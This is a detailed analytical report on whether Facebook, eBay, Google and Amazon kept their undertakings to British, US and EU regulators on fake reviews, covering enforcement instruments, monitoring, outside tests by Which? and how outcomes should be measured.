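# How well platforms have kept their undertakings to regulators on fake reviews, spam and harmful content, and what that predicts for frontier AI

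## What an undertaking is, and how to tell whether it was kept

An undertaking is a company's promise to a regulator to change its conduct, usually without admitting that it broke the law. In return, the regulator closes its case, and nobody rules on what the company did before. Warwickshire County Council's *Undertakings given by businesses* describes undertakings as "promises as to future conduct".

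Regulators in several countries have taken such promises from large online platforms over fake reviews, spam, scam advertising, hate speech and sexual exploitation. Many of those promises are now old enough that we can check whether the company kept them. The results also matter for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In 2026 the EU added to its AI Act a procedure much like the one it uses to settle with platforms. Under *Article 75b*, the AI Office, the EU's AI regulator, can make a company's commitments binding and close the case.

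### Why both sides prefer a promise

Proving a breach takes a long time. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, sets out the full route in a memo on its own powers (FTC, 2025). Its staff prosecute the complaint in a trial before an administrative law judge, and either side can appeal to the agency's commissioners. The company can then go to a federal court of appeals, and the loser there can ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. A company that settles instead signs a consent agreement and gives up its right to judicial review. After thirty days of public comment, the commissioners decide whether to make the order final. Until April 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces competition and consumer law, could not rule on a breach of consumer law itself and had to persuade a court.

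Cases about content are also hard to prove, because a platform seldom writes the fake reviews on its own pages. It is accused of doing too little about other people's, and how much would have been enough is open to argument. British law now requires anyone who publishes reviews to take "such reasonable and proportionate steps as are necessary" against fakes, and the law firm Linklaters noted in *Fake reviews* that the CMA does not expect one set of steps to suit every site. A regulator that goes to court therefore has to prove that the platform's steps were inadequate, whereas one that settles can specify the steps in the settlement.

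Settling with a regulator can take months or years. The European Commission opened proceedings over the rewards programme in TikTok Lite on 22 April 2024, and by 5 August, 105 days later, it had a binding promise to withdraw the programme, according to EU Reporter's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* (2024). The CMA opened formal investigations of Google and Amazon over fake reviews in June 2021. It avoided a trial in both cases, but took until January 2025 to accept Google's undertakings and until June 2025 to accept Amazon's.

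A regulator that settles also gives up some of its power to deter other companies. After a litigated ruling that a practice is unfair or deceptive, the FTC can seek penalties from other companies that knowingly do the same thing. It can't do this on the basis of a consent order, because the case wasn't litigated. Under its *Direct consumer enforcement guidance* (2025), the CMA will refuse an undertaking if leaving the legal question undecided would undermine deterrence.

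The attraction for the company is plainer, since a business whose undertakings the CMA accepts pays no penalty and does not have to admit liability (CMA, 2025). The CMA reserves the word "settlement" for cases in which the company admits the breach and pays a fine, discounted by up to 40%. Cochrane (2026), in *Direct consumer enforcement*, reported that the CMA settled seven cases between April and October 2026 and imposed fines of over £11.8 million. Elsewhere people use the word more loosely. The law professor Steve Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, calls the EU's binding commitments "in effect, a settlement", and they resemble British undertakings in that the company avoids a fine. Meta avoided a fine this way on 30 November 2026, according to CNA's *Meta avoids EU fine after pledge to make reporting illicit posts easier* (2026).

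So the company promises future conduct in exchange for an end to the case. How much it gives up depends on what happens if it breaks the promise and whether it would have behaved that way anyway.

### What a broken promise costs

The older British undertaking is the weakest of the formal instruments. Section 219 of the Enterprise Act 2002, in Part 8, lets a consumer-law enforcer accept an undertaking from a business it believes has broken, is breaking or is likely to break the law (Better Regulation's *Undertakings* reproduces the text). If the business breaks the undertaking, the CMA has to apply to a court, as the law firm Slaughter and May points out, and the old law provides no fines for the breach. The court can order the company to do what it promised, and the company risks punishment for contempt only if it defies that order.

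Google and Amazon both gave their fake-review undertakings under Part 8. Amazon did so two months after the stronger regime began on 6 April 2025, because the CMA had opened the case under the old rules. If a company breaks an old undertaking through conduct that also breaches current consumer law, the CMA can still pursue that conduct under its new powers. Failing to take reasonable steps against fake reviews is now itself a breach of consumer law, so a serious lapse by either company would probably qualify, though a paperwork lapse such as a late report probably would not.

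The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the CMA decide for itself whether a company has broken an undertaking. It can then impose a fixed fine of up to £150,000 or 5% of turnover, whichever is higher, plus a daily fine of up to £15,000 or 5% of daily turnover. A company with a reasonable excuse can't be fined, but the CMA can still direct it to comply. The 5% ceiling is half the 10% that applies to breaking consumer law itself, but the CMA can also reopen the original investigation when it suspects a breach. The CMA says it is very unlikely to accept a further undertaking from anyone who has broken an earlier one.

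The American form of undertaking is the consent order, which a company agrees to and is then legally bound by. The FTC normally cannot get civil penalties for a first deceptive advertisement, but it can for the breach of a consent order, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit explains in *What can you buy for $51,744*. The maximum has since risen to $53,088 per violation, according to *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* in the eCFR, the official online text of US federal regulations. If a company keeps disobeying the order, each day counts as a separate offence, according to Mondaq's *Show me the money*.

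That penalty is severe for a small firm, but a large platform would hardly notice it. If violations are counted by the day, one failure that continues for a full year comes to at most $19.4 million. The total becomes serious for a large platform only if a court treats each misled user or each fake review as a separate violation. The FTC has to sue in a federal district court to collect, so the company can contest how violations are counted.

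Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the very largest platforms and search engines can offer commitments while proceedings against them are open. Article 71, in the text that the Council of the EU published, lets the Commission make these commitments legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The Commission must reject commitments that could not ensure effective compliance. A company that breaks its commitments, intentionally or negligently, faces a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, the same ceiling as for breaking the Act itself. The Commission can also impose daily payments until the company complies. The cap on these payments is loosely worded, "5 % of the average daily income or worldwide annual turnover", and Peers reads it as 5% of a whole year's turnover for every day, which would be ruinous.

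Any breach of the commitments is immediately a breach of the Digital Services Act, as the European Commission stated in *Commission makes AliExpress’ commitments under the Digital Services Act binding* (2025). The Commission therefore needs to show only that the company broke its commitments, not that the original conduct was illegal, which was the hard part. This may matter more than the size of the fine.

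Australia's version is the court-enforceable undertaking. Under section 87B of the Competition and Consumer Act, the consumer regulator accepts a written promise from a company and goes to court if it believes the company has broken it. The court can order the company to comply, give up what it gained from the breach and compensate the people who lost by it. The communications regulator accepts similar undertakings about spam.

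The equivalent in criminal law is the deferred prosecution agreement. Prosecutors file a charge and suspend it for a fixed term while the company pays a penalty, reforms its controls and sometimes accepts an independent monitor. If the company keeps the terms, prosecutors drop the charge. If it does not, they can go to trial, usually with a statement of facts the company has already accepted, which makes the threat of trial strong. Most of these agreements come from bribery and fraud cases, and they fit badly when the complaint is that a platform moderated its content poorly.

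A voluntary code differs from all of these because a company signs it with no case open against it. The regulator therefore has no case to reopen if the company stops complying, and the company can leave the code. Breaking the code brings only embarrassment, with two exceptions. In the United States, a company that publicly claims to follow a code and does not may be deceiving consumers, which is unlawful in itself. In the EU, a platform that has already broken certain duties under the Digital Services Act must submit an action plan, which may include a commitment to join a code.

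### Who does the checking

Usually the company itself checks whether it has kept an undertaking. According to Linklaters' summary, Google's undertakings to the CMA require it to appoint a compliance officer and to send the regulator its own internal evaluations at least once a year. The company has the data and the engineers, so it can check more easily than anyone else, but it also has a strong incentive to choose flattering measures.

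An assessor is a firm that reports to the regulator on a company's compliance. Assessors get inside access that the public doesn't have, but the company usually pays them. An assessor who works through a checklist of controls can also certify that each one exists without finding out whether any of them works.

A monitoring trustee is an independent person who checks commitments and reports to the regulator. The shopping site AliExpress has both a trustee and a dedicated internal team, which assesses all the commitments throughout their five-year term. The company reports to the trustee, who gives the Commission a view after an initial phase, after the first and second years, and whenever something anomalous turns up. The trustee's routine reports therefore stop about three years before the commitments end.

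Regulators can also check compliance themselves. The FTC says it monitors all its orders. In Britain, the CMA must record the undertakings it accepts and any reviews it does of their effectiveness, but it has to publish a report on effectiveness only if a minister asks for one. The CMA also says it will not accept an undertaking if compliance and effectiveness would be difficult to monitor. That rule is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with any promise to reduce something secretive, such as paid reviews. The European Commission has wider powers. It can order a platform to give access to its databases and explain its algorithms, and can bring in outside experts and auditors.

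The remaining checker is someone with no official role who uses the service as an ordinary user would, such as a consumer group that searches for fake-review sellers or a journalist who reports an illegal post and waits to see what happens. An outside test comes closest to what the public experiences, but the tester sees only a small sample and usually cannot explain the results.

### Four tests and a baseline

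To say that a company "kept" an undertaking can mean quite different things. Four tests separate them:

- Did the company install the measure it promised?
- Did its activity rise? An output measure answers this: a count of what the company did, such as groups removed or accounts banned.
- Did the harm fall? That takes an outcome measure, a count of the harm that remains, such as the fake reviews a shopper still meets.
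- Did it last, once the publicity and the reporting duties had ended?

Follow-through here means that the company put the measure in place, that it worked and that it lasted. A company can fully comply with an undertaking that requires only procedures and still fail to reduce harm. The fault then lies mostly with whoever drafted the undertaking.

The four tests also need a baseline of what the company was doing before it gave the undertaking. The CMA said that Amazon's undertakings "build on Amazon's existing processes", which could mean a real improvement or a commitment to do roughly what Amazon already did. Nobody outside the company can tell which without figures from before the undertaking, and a measure that predates the undertaking is no evidence that undertakings work.

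The measures that companies publish are output measures, such as the number of removals, and they are hard to interpret. A rise in removals may mean that detection has improved or that there is more abuse to detect, and a fall may mean that the abusers have gone or that the company has stopped looking. An example with invented numbers shows how much output and outcome can differ. A social network has 500 live groups in which sellers pay for fake reviews on a shopping site.

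| Invented figures | Six months before the undertaking | First six months after | Next six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups the network removed | 300 | 1,000 | 250 |
| Groups that organisers opened | 300 | 1,000 | 250 |
| Groups live at the end | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Fakes in an outside tester's sample of 1,000 reviews | 120 | 120 | 120 |

The number of live groups at the end of a period is the number at the start, plus those opened, minus those removed. In the first six months after the undertaking, that is 500 + 1,000 − 1,000 = 500, because organisers reopen each group under a new name soon after the network removes it. The network can truthfully announce 1,000 removals, but it was already removing 300 before the undertaking, so the increase is 700. The shopper is no better off at any point, and a year later the network is removing fewer groups than it did before the undertaking.

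The last row, the share of reviews that are fake, matters more than the count of groups. A reopened group may have lost most of its members, in which case a count of 500 groups would not reflect a real improvement, but the share would. The share also helps detect displacement, where the banned activity moves to another service or changes form. If the organisers left for a private messaging app, the network's count of groups would fall to zero while fake reviews kept appearing on the shopping site.

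Even with a good outcome measure, a small outside test can miss a modest success or show one that did not happen. With samples of 1,000, for example, a drop from 120 fakes to 100 could easily be chance. The undertaking may also have had some effect even if the number of fakes stays flat, because the trade in fakes might have grown without it. Finding out would require a comparison with a similar platform that had given no undertaking.

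## Facebook and eBay: the trade in fake reviews

Much of the trade in fake reviews runs through Facebook groups that exist to raise the ratings of products on Amazon. An agent working for a seller posts pictures of products in a group. A member chooses one, buys it on Amazon with their own money and writes a five-star review, and the agent refunds the price only after that. *How Facebook fuels Amazon's fake reviews* (Spary, 2022) describes how researchers at Which?, a British consumer group, bought four products this way and reviewed them honestly, at two or three stars. None of the agents refunded them, and all pressed for a better score.

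Which? first found Facebook groups trading in fake reviews in 2018. Two of the largest had up to 87,000 members between them, according to Adams in *Watchdog Uncovers Fake Review Factories on Facebook*. The CMA ran its own searches between November 2018 and June 2019, and found 26 Facebook groups trading in reviews and more than 100 eBay listings offering them for sale. On 20 June 2019 it wrote to both companies, telling them to remove what it had found and keep it from coming back. It did not accuse either company of allowing the trade on purpose. It cited 2008 consumer regulations that required traders to exercise "professional diligence", so a court case against Facebook would probably have depended on whether the company had tried hard enough.

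### The commitments of 2020

The CMA published commitments from both companies on 8 January 2020. Two short notes, the CMA's *Facebook* and the CMA's *eBay*, contain the terms.

eBay's commitments mostly recorded work it had already done. It had permanently banned 140 users, 53 of them from the CMA's findings and 87 from its own search, and had suspended another 176 for a time. It had also updated the filters that block listings for reviews. For the future, it agreed to check by hand whether the filters worked, to consider adding words and phrases when someone reported a listing that had slipped through, and to help the authorities with any enforcement against its users.

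Facebook had removed 188 groups and pages (25 that the CMA had identified and 163 that it found itself) and disabled 24 accounts. Its promises were much more conditional than eBay's. It would take "sufficiently regular action" to find and remove the trade until the end of March 2020, without specifying how often. It was testing automated detection and would tell the CMA by the same date whether it could use it. If it could not, it had to explain why and continue the regular action until the end of 2021 at the latest.

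One of Facebook's promises did have a firm deadline. By 30 June 2020, it would restrict people who had repeatedly traded in reviews from creating or running groups. Facebook also agreed to report the results of its searches to the CMA, but it did not have to publish them, and the commitments did not provide for outside testing.

A Facebook spokesperson conceded at the time that there was "more work to do", according to City A.M.'s *Facebook and Ebay pledge to combat trading of fake reviews*. In May 2020 Facebook extended its commitments to Instagram, which it owns. Instagram removed 76 profiles and had until 31 July to rewrite its guidelines, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

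### What Which? found on Facebook

Which? had already tested Facebook in August 2019, between the CMA's letter and the commitments. Walsh reported in *Facebook still flooded with fake review groups, warns Which?* that its researchers picked ten groups with "Amazon" in their names, whose total membership had grown from 85,647 to 105,669 in thirty days. (Which? called this a rise of nearly 19%, but its figures give 23%.) Walsh suspected that Facebook had closed some groups and that their members had moved to the remaining ones. Facebook was also helping people to move, because its "suggested for you" page kept recommending similar groups to the researchers. Facebook removed nine of the ten groups after Which? reported them, and said it was improving its tools and expanding its safety and security team to 30,000.

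The most direct test of the commitments came in August 2020, some weeks after the deadline for restricting repeat offenders. Researchers typed "Amazon review" into Facebook's search box and examined the first 25 results. Walsh reports in *Facebook failing to stop the trading of fake reviews* that 16 were plainly trading in reviews and had more than 200,000 members in total. Which? counted nearly 16,000 posts in a single day but only "at least 82,000" over a month, although the daily rate would give nearly half a million. The monthly total is probably far too low, likely because Facebook stopped displaying exact post counts at 10,000 per group, as it had in 2019. The busiest group had 6,406 posts in one day and at that rate would have reached the limit the next day.

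The CMA promised to raise the findings with Facebook urgently. Eight months later, on 9 April 2021, it announced that it had intervened again after a follow-up investigation found the trade continuing on Facebook and Instagram. Facebook had removed a further 16,000 groups. It would also suspend or ban people who repeatedly created such groups, introduce new automated detection, make the groups harder to find in searches, and set up a process to check that these measures kept working. The CMA's chief executive, Andrea Coscelli, called it "disappointing" that the company had taken over a year. The measure against repeat offenders was more than nine months later than the date in Facebook's commitments.

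The 16,000 removals cast doubt on Facebook's earlier effort, which had removed 188 groups and pages by January 2020. Either the trade had grown enormously in fifteen months or Facebook had not looked very hard the first time. The Which? tests point towards the second explanation, since a researcher could find dozens of groups in minutes. The CMA did not say how many groups remained, so the figure measures Facebook's activity but not its effect on the trade.

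Which? searched Facebook again between June and November 2021, using terms such as "Amazon five star review" and "free AMZ", and found 18 groups aimed at British users. They again had more than 200,000 members, and some had existed since 2011. Facebook now sometimes warned that a search term was associated with fraud, but the researchers got past the warning by clicking "continue". Meta, Facebook's renamed parent company, said the research "confirms that those measures have been effective", because it had removed many of the groups before Which? approached it. This is some evidence that Facebook's detection had improved, but it is weak, because the researchers had already found and joined the groups by then, and Meta's only figure was again "more than 16,000 groups".

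By spring 2023 the trade had spread to reviews on Google and the review site Trustpilot. Walsh, in *Facebook fake review groups targeting Amazon, Google and Trustpilot*, reported 14 groups with more than 62,000 members. A search for "AMZ reviews" produced a warning, but a search for "Amazon reviews" still led to the groups without one, two years after Facebook promised to make them harder to find. Meta removed the groups and repeated a sentence it had used after the 2021 test: "While no enforcement is perfect, we continue to invest in new technologies".

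| Which? test | How researchers found the groups | Groups | Members | Posts in a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | Chose ten with "Amazon" in the name | 10 | 105,669 | over 55,000 |
| August 2020 | Searched "Amazon review", took the first 25 results | 16 | over 200,000 | at least 82,000 |
| June to November 2021 | Searched several phrases, kept groups aimed at Britain | 18 | over 200,000 | no total |
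| March and April 2023 | Searched for Amazon, Google and Trustpilot reviews | 14 | over 62,000 | no total |

The figures in the members column are not a clean time series, so their rise and steep fall may not reflect a real trend. The researchers chose the ten groups of 2019 from dozens, so that total depends on how many they examined. Only the 2020 test had a rule that others could repeat exactly, and Which? did not repeat it. The 2021 test left out groups aimed at other countries, and the 2023 test added two more review sites. The member counts include agents and count people who belonged to several groups more than once. Facebook also removed whatever Which? reported, so each test changed what the next one could find.

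The fall in 2023 may still be partly real. Nearly 17,000 of the 62,000 members were in groups for Google reviews, which leaves at most about 45,000 in groups for Amazon reviews, far below the 200,000 of 2020. Even a rough method should detect a difference of that size. But the agents may also have moved somewhere harder to search. In 2021 researchers had already seen agents post QR codes in the groups to draw members to other messaging services. None of the four tests measured how many fake reviews Amazon shoppers saw, which is the outcome that matters.

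The tests show that on four occasions, three of them after the commitments, an ordinary user could find large groups trading in reviews just by searching. That is enough to say that Facebook had not done what it promised in January 2020, and the CMA reached much the same conclusion in its own investigation.

Other companies' dealings with Facebook were similar. In 2022 Amazon sued the administrators of more than 10,000 Facebook groups. It said it had reported more than 10,000 groups to Meta since 2020, and that Meta had taken down "more than half" and was still investigating others. Amazon has an interest in blaming Facebook for reviews that appear on Amazon, but even so, that is a poor removal rate. In the same year Which? paid a broker for reviews of an invented business and reported 29 fake reviewer profiles to Facebook. Facebook removed 18 at first and took more than a month to remove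 the rest, although it had promised in 2020 to act promptly on such reports.

### How sellers got past the word filters

Facebook did install some kind of filter, and the best evidence is how sellers tried to avoid it. In the 2020 test, administrators told members not to write "refund", "review" or "5 stars", so sellers wrote "revie-ws", "r*fund" and "p*y-pal" instead. A year later, the posts included "Ne3d R3vi3w Full Fr33 product".

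The trick works because a simple filter checks text against a list of forbidden words that doesn't include "r3vi3w", while a human reader barely notices the change. Facebook can add each new spelling to the list, but sellers can easily invent another. Software that analyses the meaning of a whole post would do better, as would software that analyses behaviour, such as hundreds of strangers posting product photographs in one group every day. It is unclear whether the automated detection that Facebook announced in 2021 used either method.

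Sellers could not fully disguise a group's name, because it had to contain something new customers would search for, so administrators protected their groups in other ways. Most of the groups in the 2021 test had changed their names at least once, which let them keep their members, and as early as 2019 administrators were listing back-up groups in case Facebook closed the original. Some also mixed the trade with legitimate activity, such as one group in the 2023 test that offered genuine advice to Amazon sellers alongside free products for reviews.

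### Why eBay came out clean

In August 2019 Which? found only one eBay listing for five-star reviews, and in August 2020 it found none. eBay had therefore removed most of the trade within about six weeks of the CMA's letter, five months before it gave any commitments. The letter may have prompted this, but the commitments can at most have helped to stop the trade returning. It is unclear how long the trade stayed off the site, because the Which? tests of 2021, 2022 and 2023 did not cover eBay.

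Part of the difference between the two companies comes from the form the trade took. On eBay, people sold reviews through ordinary public listings, which strangers find by searching, so a seller who writes "r*vew" to avoid the filter also hides the listing from customers. Members of a Facebook group already know what is on offer, so sellers there can use code words without losing business. This explains why Facebook found it hard to filter posts, but not why it failed to find the groups, whose names were as public as any eBay listing.

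The way Facebook designed its search seems to explain that better. The company decides which groups its search box returns, which ones it recommends and which terms produce a warning. Blocking the term "Amazon review" would also have hidden results that were not clearly trading in reviews, which made up nine of the first 25 in 2020. But an employee could have read through 25 results in an afternoon and done so again every week, and it is hard to see what technical obstacle would have prevented this.

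Critics of platforms tend to explain such failures by revenue. Osborne (2026), in *Five Stars Only*, a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, asks whether platforms have a financial interest in letting fake reviews persist. The comparison with eBay gives this explanation only limited support. eBay normally took a commission on sales, so it stood to earn money directly from the listings, but it removed them anyway. Facebook had sold some advertisements for the trade, which it told the CMA it had taken down, and busy groups keep people on the site. Nobody has published an estimate of what the groups were worth to Facebook, but it was probably trivial compared with the company's total revenue. Facebook seems more likely to have lacked urgency than to have wanted to protect the income, since the misleading ratings appeared on Amazon and not on Facebook.

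Displacement may also have made eBay's record look better than it was, since anyone who lost a listing there could move to Facebook, where the customers already were. Agents on Facebook could move to other platforms too. In October 2021 Which? posed as a reviewer on Twitter, contacted 30 agents and received details of 53,065 Amazon listings from the 19 who replied.

### What followed the broken promises

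No sanction followed. The commitments seem to have been even weaker than the Part 8 undertakings that Google and Amazon later gave over reviews on their own sites. Neither published note mentions the Enterprise Act or a penalty for breach. To punish Facebook, the CMA would have had to go to court and prove a breach of the underlying consumer law.

In April 2021 the CMA warned that it would "not hesitate to take further action", and it gave a similar warning after the 2021 test, this time mentioning the courts. It does not appear to have acted on either warning. The CMA's case page, *Fake and misleading online reviews trading*, lists no development after 9 April 2021. Facebook's duty to report to the regulator under the 2020 commitments expired by the end of 2021, so it no longer applied when Which? found the groups again in 2023.

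The CMA has since used its new powers to open five investigations into fake and misleading reviews, covering Autotrader, Feefo, Dignity, Just Eat and Pasta Evangelists, according to its *Fake and misleading reviews*. It opened a case against Meta in October 2026, but that case concerns the company's terms for news publishers and other content businesses. The new law may not fit Facebook's part in the trade well. It expressly bans offering fake reviews, as the law firm Reed Smith notes, and that ban covers the agents. But the duty to take reasonable steps against fakes falls on whoever publishes the reviews, which here is Amazon. Against Facebook, the CMA would probably have to argue about professional diligence, as it would have in 2019.

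Which? does not appear to have counted the groups again since 2023, so there is no recent British figure. In October 2026, Osborne described black markets for Amazon and Google reviews that still operate openly, often through Facebook, and recommended harsher penalties for the people involved and stricter bans on search terms. Facebook had promised the CMA a version of each measure in April 2021.

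## Google and Amazon: fake reviews on their own pages

The reviews that agents bought through Facebook groups ended up on Amazon and, later, on Google. On 22 May 2020, four months after Facebook gave its commitments, the CMA began examining how several sites that publish reviews detected and investigated fakes. It opened formal cases against Google and Amazon on 25 June 2021. Google signed its undertakings on 19 December 2024 and Amazon on 8 May 2025, according to the CMA's public case page, *Online reviews*. The CMA published each text about a month after the company signed it.

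### What the delay cost

Google signed its undertakings nearly three and a half years after the formal case opened, and Amazon signed nearly four years after. The European Commission settled with TikTok much faster, but withdrawing one rewards programme is much simpler than changing how a company polices millions of reviews.

Nobody appears to have estimated how much shoppers lost in the meantime. The CMA usually cites an estimate that online reviews potentially influence £23 billion of spending a year across six sectors. That estimate is about ten years old and includes spending influenced by honest reviews. If fake reviews had misdirected 1% of that spending (an invented share), the loss would have been £230 million a year, or about £800 million between the opening of the formal case and Google's signature.

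The problem was at least well known. Three months before the formal cases began, Which? (2021) reported that fake Google reviews were boosting British businesses. In its June 2020 survey, 46% of people who had recently used reviews of local businesses had read them on Google. When the CMA opened its investigation in May 2020, it listed sellers attaching one product's reviews to another. Amazon did not promise to deal with the practice until five years later.

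The delay also had a legal disadvantage, because both companies gave the older, weaker kind of undertaking. Google signed 108 days before the CMA gained its new powers, and Amazon signed 32 days after. Linklaters thought the timing of Google's undertakings was unlikely to be a coincidence.

Some of the benefit, though, probably arrived before either company signed anything. The CMA accepts that Amazon improved its systems after the investigation opened, and eBay had likewise cleared most of the listings at issue within weeks of a letter. An open case can evidently change what a company does, so the companies were not simply inactive during the years of negotiation.

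### What Google promised

Google's undertakings cover reviews of businesses and services, but not products, on Google Search and Google Maps. Google must assess the risk from fake reviews every year, and again before any significant change to the site. It must set thresholds for how much evidence it needs to remove a review, and keep them up to date. It must also make it easy for people to report a fake review, or a business that offers a reward for a good review, even if the business made the offer in person. "Priority flaggers", who include local consumer-law officers from Trading Standards, can report fakes too.

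Google's undertakings are most specific about the penalties for businesses. When Google finds that a British business has boosted its rating with fake reviews, it must put a prominent warning on the business's profile and block new reviews. If the business reoffends, Google must also take down all its existing reviews. The first sanction lasts at least 30 days, and later ones last 60 and then 180. The CMA describes the heaviest sanction as deleting a firm's reviews "for 6 months or more", which in practice means hiding them.

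Hiding every review would seriously punish a restaurant with hundreds of genuine ones. The first sanction is much milder, since the business keeps its genuine reviews and waits a month for new ones. Whether that deters anyone depends on how likely Google is to catch them, which depends on thresholds that neither Google nor the CMA has disclosed. The law firm Travers Smith (2025) says Google can delay a first sanction while the business objects or appeals, though not indefinitely. Google must apply later sanctions at once, even if the business appeals.

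People who repeatedly post fake reviews of British businesses have their reviews deleted and are barred from posting more, wherever in the world they live. This matters because buyers of fake reviews can easily hire reviewers abroad.

Google cannot change the sanctions on businesses for three years. After that it can adjust them, but they must still grow more severe with the frequency and nature of the offence. Its compliance officer advises the company and deals with the CMA. Google must also report for three years, until roughly the end of 2027.

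### What Amazon promised

Amazon's undertaking is longer than Google's, and its stated aim is closer to an outcome. The *Undertaking to the Competition and Markets Authority* requires Amazon to design its measures to stop fake reviews on its British store from influencing what shoppers buy, including through star ratings and review counts. Amazon does not have to find every fake review, and it chooses most of the thresholds and numerical targets itself.

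Like Google, Amazon must assess risks, and it must deal with any material risk within 90 days or write a plan and limit the risk in the meantime. It can't exempt any category of review, reviewer or seller from its checks without first assessing how that would affect shoppers. It must also take account of removed reviews when it awards the "Amazon's Choice" label, which goes to products rated four stars or more, so that a product can't keep a label it earned with fake reviews.

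When a review meets the threshold for a fake, Amazon must remove it within a target period. If the review looks suspicious but falls short of the threshold, Amazon must reduce its effect, for example by showing it less prominently or giving it less weight in the star rating. This is sensible because a company that could only remove reviews or leave them alone would have to either delete some honest ones or count probable fakes in full.

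Amazon must give customers an easy way to report a review as fake, and must investigate every report that meets its own criteria. It must also investigate all reports from "trusted flaggers", who are the CMA, the national Trading Standards bodies and anyone else Amazon chooses.

The undertaking also covers catalogue abuse, in which a seller edits Amazon's catalogue so that the reviews of one product appear on another. The CMA's example is a pair of five-star headphones whose reviews mostly describe a phone charger. The reviews may all be genuine, so software that looks for fake writing would miss this. Amazon has to check sellers' changes to the catalogue and correct any abused listings. Products that differ only in minor ways, such as colour, size or flavour, can still share reviews.

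Sellers who meet the threshold for the heaviest sanction lose the right to sell on the site, and reviewers who meet it lose the right to review. In both cases Amazon must also remove the associated reviews unless it has extra evidence that they are genuine. It must have systems to stop sanctioned users from continuing through linked accounts. Linked accounts were one of the weaknesses in Facebook's handling of repeat offenders.

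Amazon's undertaking doesn't require it to do anything about honest reviews that have gone missing. It defines abuse as conduct that generates fake reviews, so a seller who pays an unhappy customer to delete a bad review seems to fall outside it. This happens on other platforms. Which? described a London firm of solicitors that offered a dissatisfied client £300 on condition that the client removed a negative review from Google and Facebook.

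### How much of it was new

Google was already using its main sanctions before it signed the undertakings. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Maps Fake Review Notice On Business Profile* (2024), published twelve weeks before Google signed, shows a British business profile with the warning "Suspected fake reviews were recently removed from this place". Google's policy at the time listed the warning, the block on new reviews and the temporary removal of existing ones. Slashdot's *Google Maps is Cracking Down on Fake Reviews* repeated a news report that Google had introduced these restrictions in Britain earlier in 2024. TechRadar's *Google Maps will now warn you about businesses with fake reviews* reported that businesses could appeal.

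So the sanction near the top of the CMA's January 2025 announcement was at least four months old. But Google had introduced it about three years into the formal investigation, and at first only users in Britain saw the warnings, which suggests that the CMA's pressure had something to do with it. The undertakings added a minimum length for each sanction, a fixed scale for repeat offenders and a three-year ban on weakening either.

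Google later showed alerts about suspicious five-star reviews in the United States and India, and announced in *New ways AI helps keep business information trustworthy* that it would extend them worldwide. Perhaps Google liked the measure and would have adopted it without the CMA. Or perhaps it built the system because of the British case, and extending it then took little extra work. The alerts appeared in Britain first, which slightly favours the second explanation.

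According to Amazon's undertaking, the measures are "in many cases a continuation of" what Amazon already did, and Amazon intends to carry out the risk assessments, monitoring and evaluation within its ordinary business. The undertaking doesn't identify which measures were new. The firmest additions are probably Amazon's duties to the CMA, which are to submit reports, fix problems by set deadlines, and notify the CMA within 15 working days if Amazon suspects that it has materially broken the undertaking.

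### What the CMA knows and the public does not

Amazon's first statement to the CMA was due on 5 September 2025, 120 days after it signed the undertakings. It must then send annual statements for three years, the first of which was due by late August 2026 at the latest. Each must include the proportion of sellers and reviewers that Amazon sanctioned, its main performance figures and copies of its important evaluations.

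Those evaluations must cover how far fake reviews and catalogue abuse have affected overall ratings and review counts. This outcome measure is better than anything Facebook had to provide. But Amazon has to show the trend in its main figures only from the day it signed, so the CMA may not be able to compare them with figures from earlier years, when Amazon was already making improvements.

By now the CMA should hold at least two statements from Amazon and one evaluation from Google. As of January 2026 its case page listed no compliance report from either company, and the CMA does not appear to have published one since.

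The CMA has published such reports from Google before. In a competition case over Google's plans to change its Chrome browser, it published the company's quarterly progress reports on its commitments and a summary of third-party tests, according to the CMA's *Investigation into Google's 'Privacy Sandbox' browser changes*. Publishing reports may be harder in the consumer-law cases, because Part 9 of the Enterprise Act restricts what the CMA can disclose. But the CMA could have asked both companies to publish a short annual summary themselves as part of the deal.

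The published version of Amazon's undertaking also leaves several numbers blank, including the targets for how quickly Amazon investigates a report and removes a fake review. Hiding the thresholds makes sense, because a seller who knew them could stay just below them. The case for hiding the time targets is much weaker. A seller gains little from knowing how many days Amazon has to remove a review it has already judged fake, but a consumer group could use that number to check whether Amazon meets its target.

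If the CMA finds that Amazon is not doing what it promised, it can recommend a change. Amazon then has 30 days to adopt it, offer a plan for adopting it or explain why it will not. If Amazon refuses, the CMA's remedy is to apply to a court. Nobody outside the company checks Amazon's reports before the CMA gets them. The person responsible for compliance is an Amazon employee, although the CMA had to agree to the appointment and Amazon must not punish that person for being truthful.

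### The outside evidence since 2025

No published British test seems to have measured how many fake reviews remain on either site since the undertakings took effect. To indicate the scale of the problem in March 2026, the CMA quoted research from a source called Truth Engine suggesting that "up to 50%" of online reviews are fake, which could mean any share from zero to half. It also cited a 2022 survey in which 87% of consumers believed they had read a fake review. Neither figure came from Google or Amazon or could show a change since 2025.

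The most recent outside evidence is the Canadian report on the open trade in reviews, in which Osborne also found that as detection has improved, brokers have found new ways to avoid it. This makes it unlikely that either company has solved the problem worldwide. It is much weaker evidence about Britain, because Amazon's undertaking covers only its British store and Google's sanctions covered British businesses first. Google planned to extend them to some businesses elsewhere, including in the EU, by the end of 2025. The existence of an open market also doesn't show how many fake reviews stay on either company's pages.

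Canada could also serve as a comparison for Britain. Osborne wants regulators to make review sites ban offenders, demote their products in search results and warn consumers, and Google and Amazon have already promised most of this in Britain. Someone could take the same random sample of products from Amazon's British and Canadian stores every six months and judge the reviews in the same way. The difference between the two stores would be an estimate of what the undertaking achieved. It would be rough because Amazon may apply the same systems everywhere, and because Canada's Competition Bureau is investigating Amazon too. The Bureau is examining whether the company has a "business interest" in leaving fakes up, and has made no finding.

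Counting Google's warnings would be easier but would need a large sample. In 2024 the writer at Search Engine Roundtable looked through close to 100 listings and found no warnings. Even if one business in a hundred had a warning, a search of 100 would miss them all more than a third of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). A count of several thousand British profiles would give a usable figure, but it would still be an output measure, because a business with no warning may be honest or may have escaped detection.

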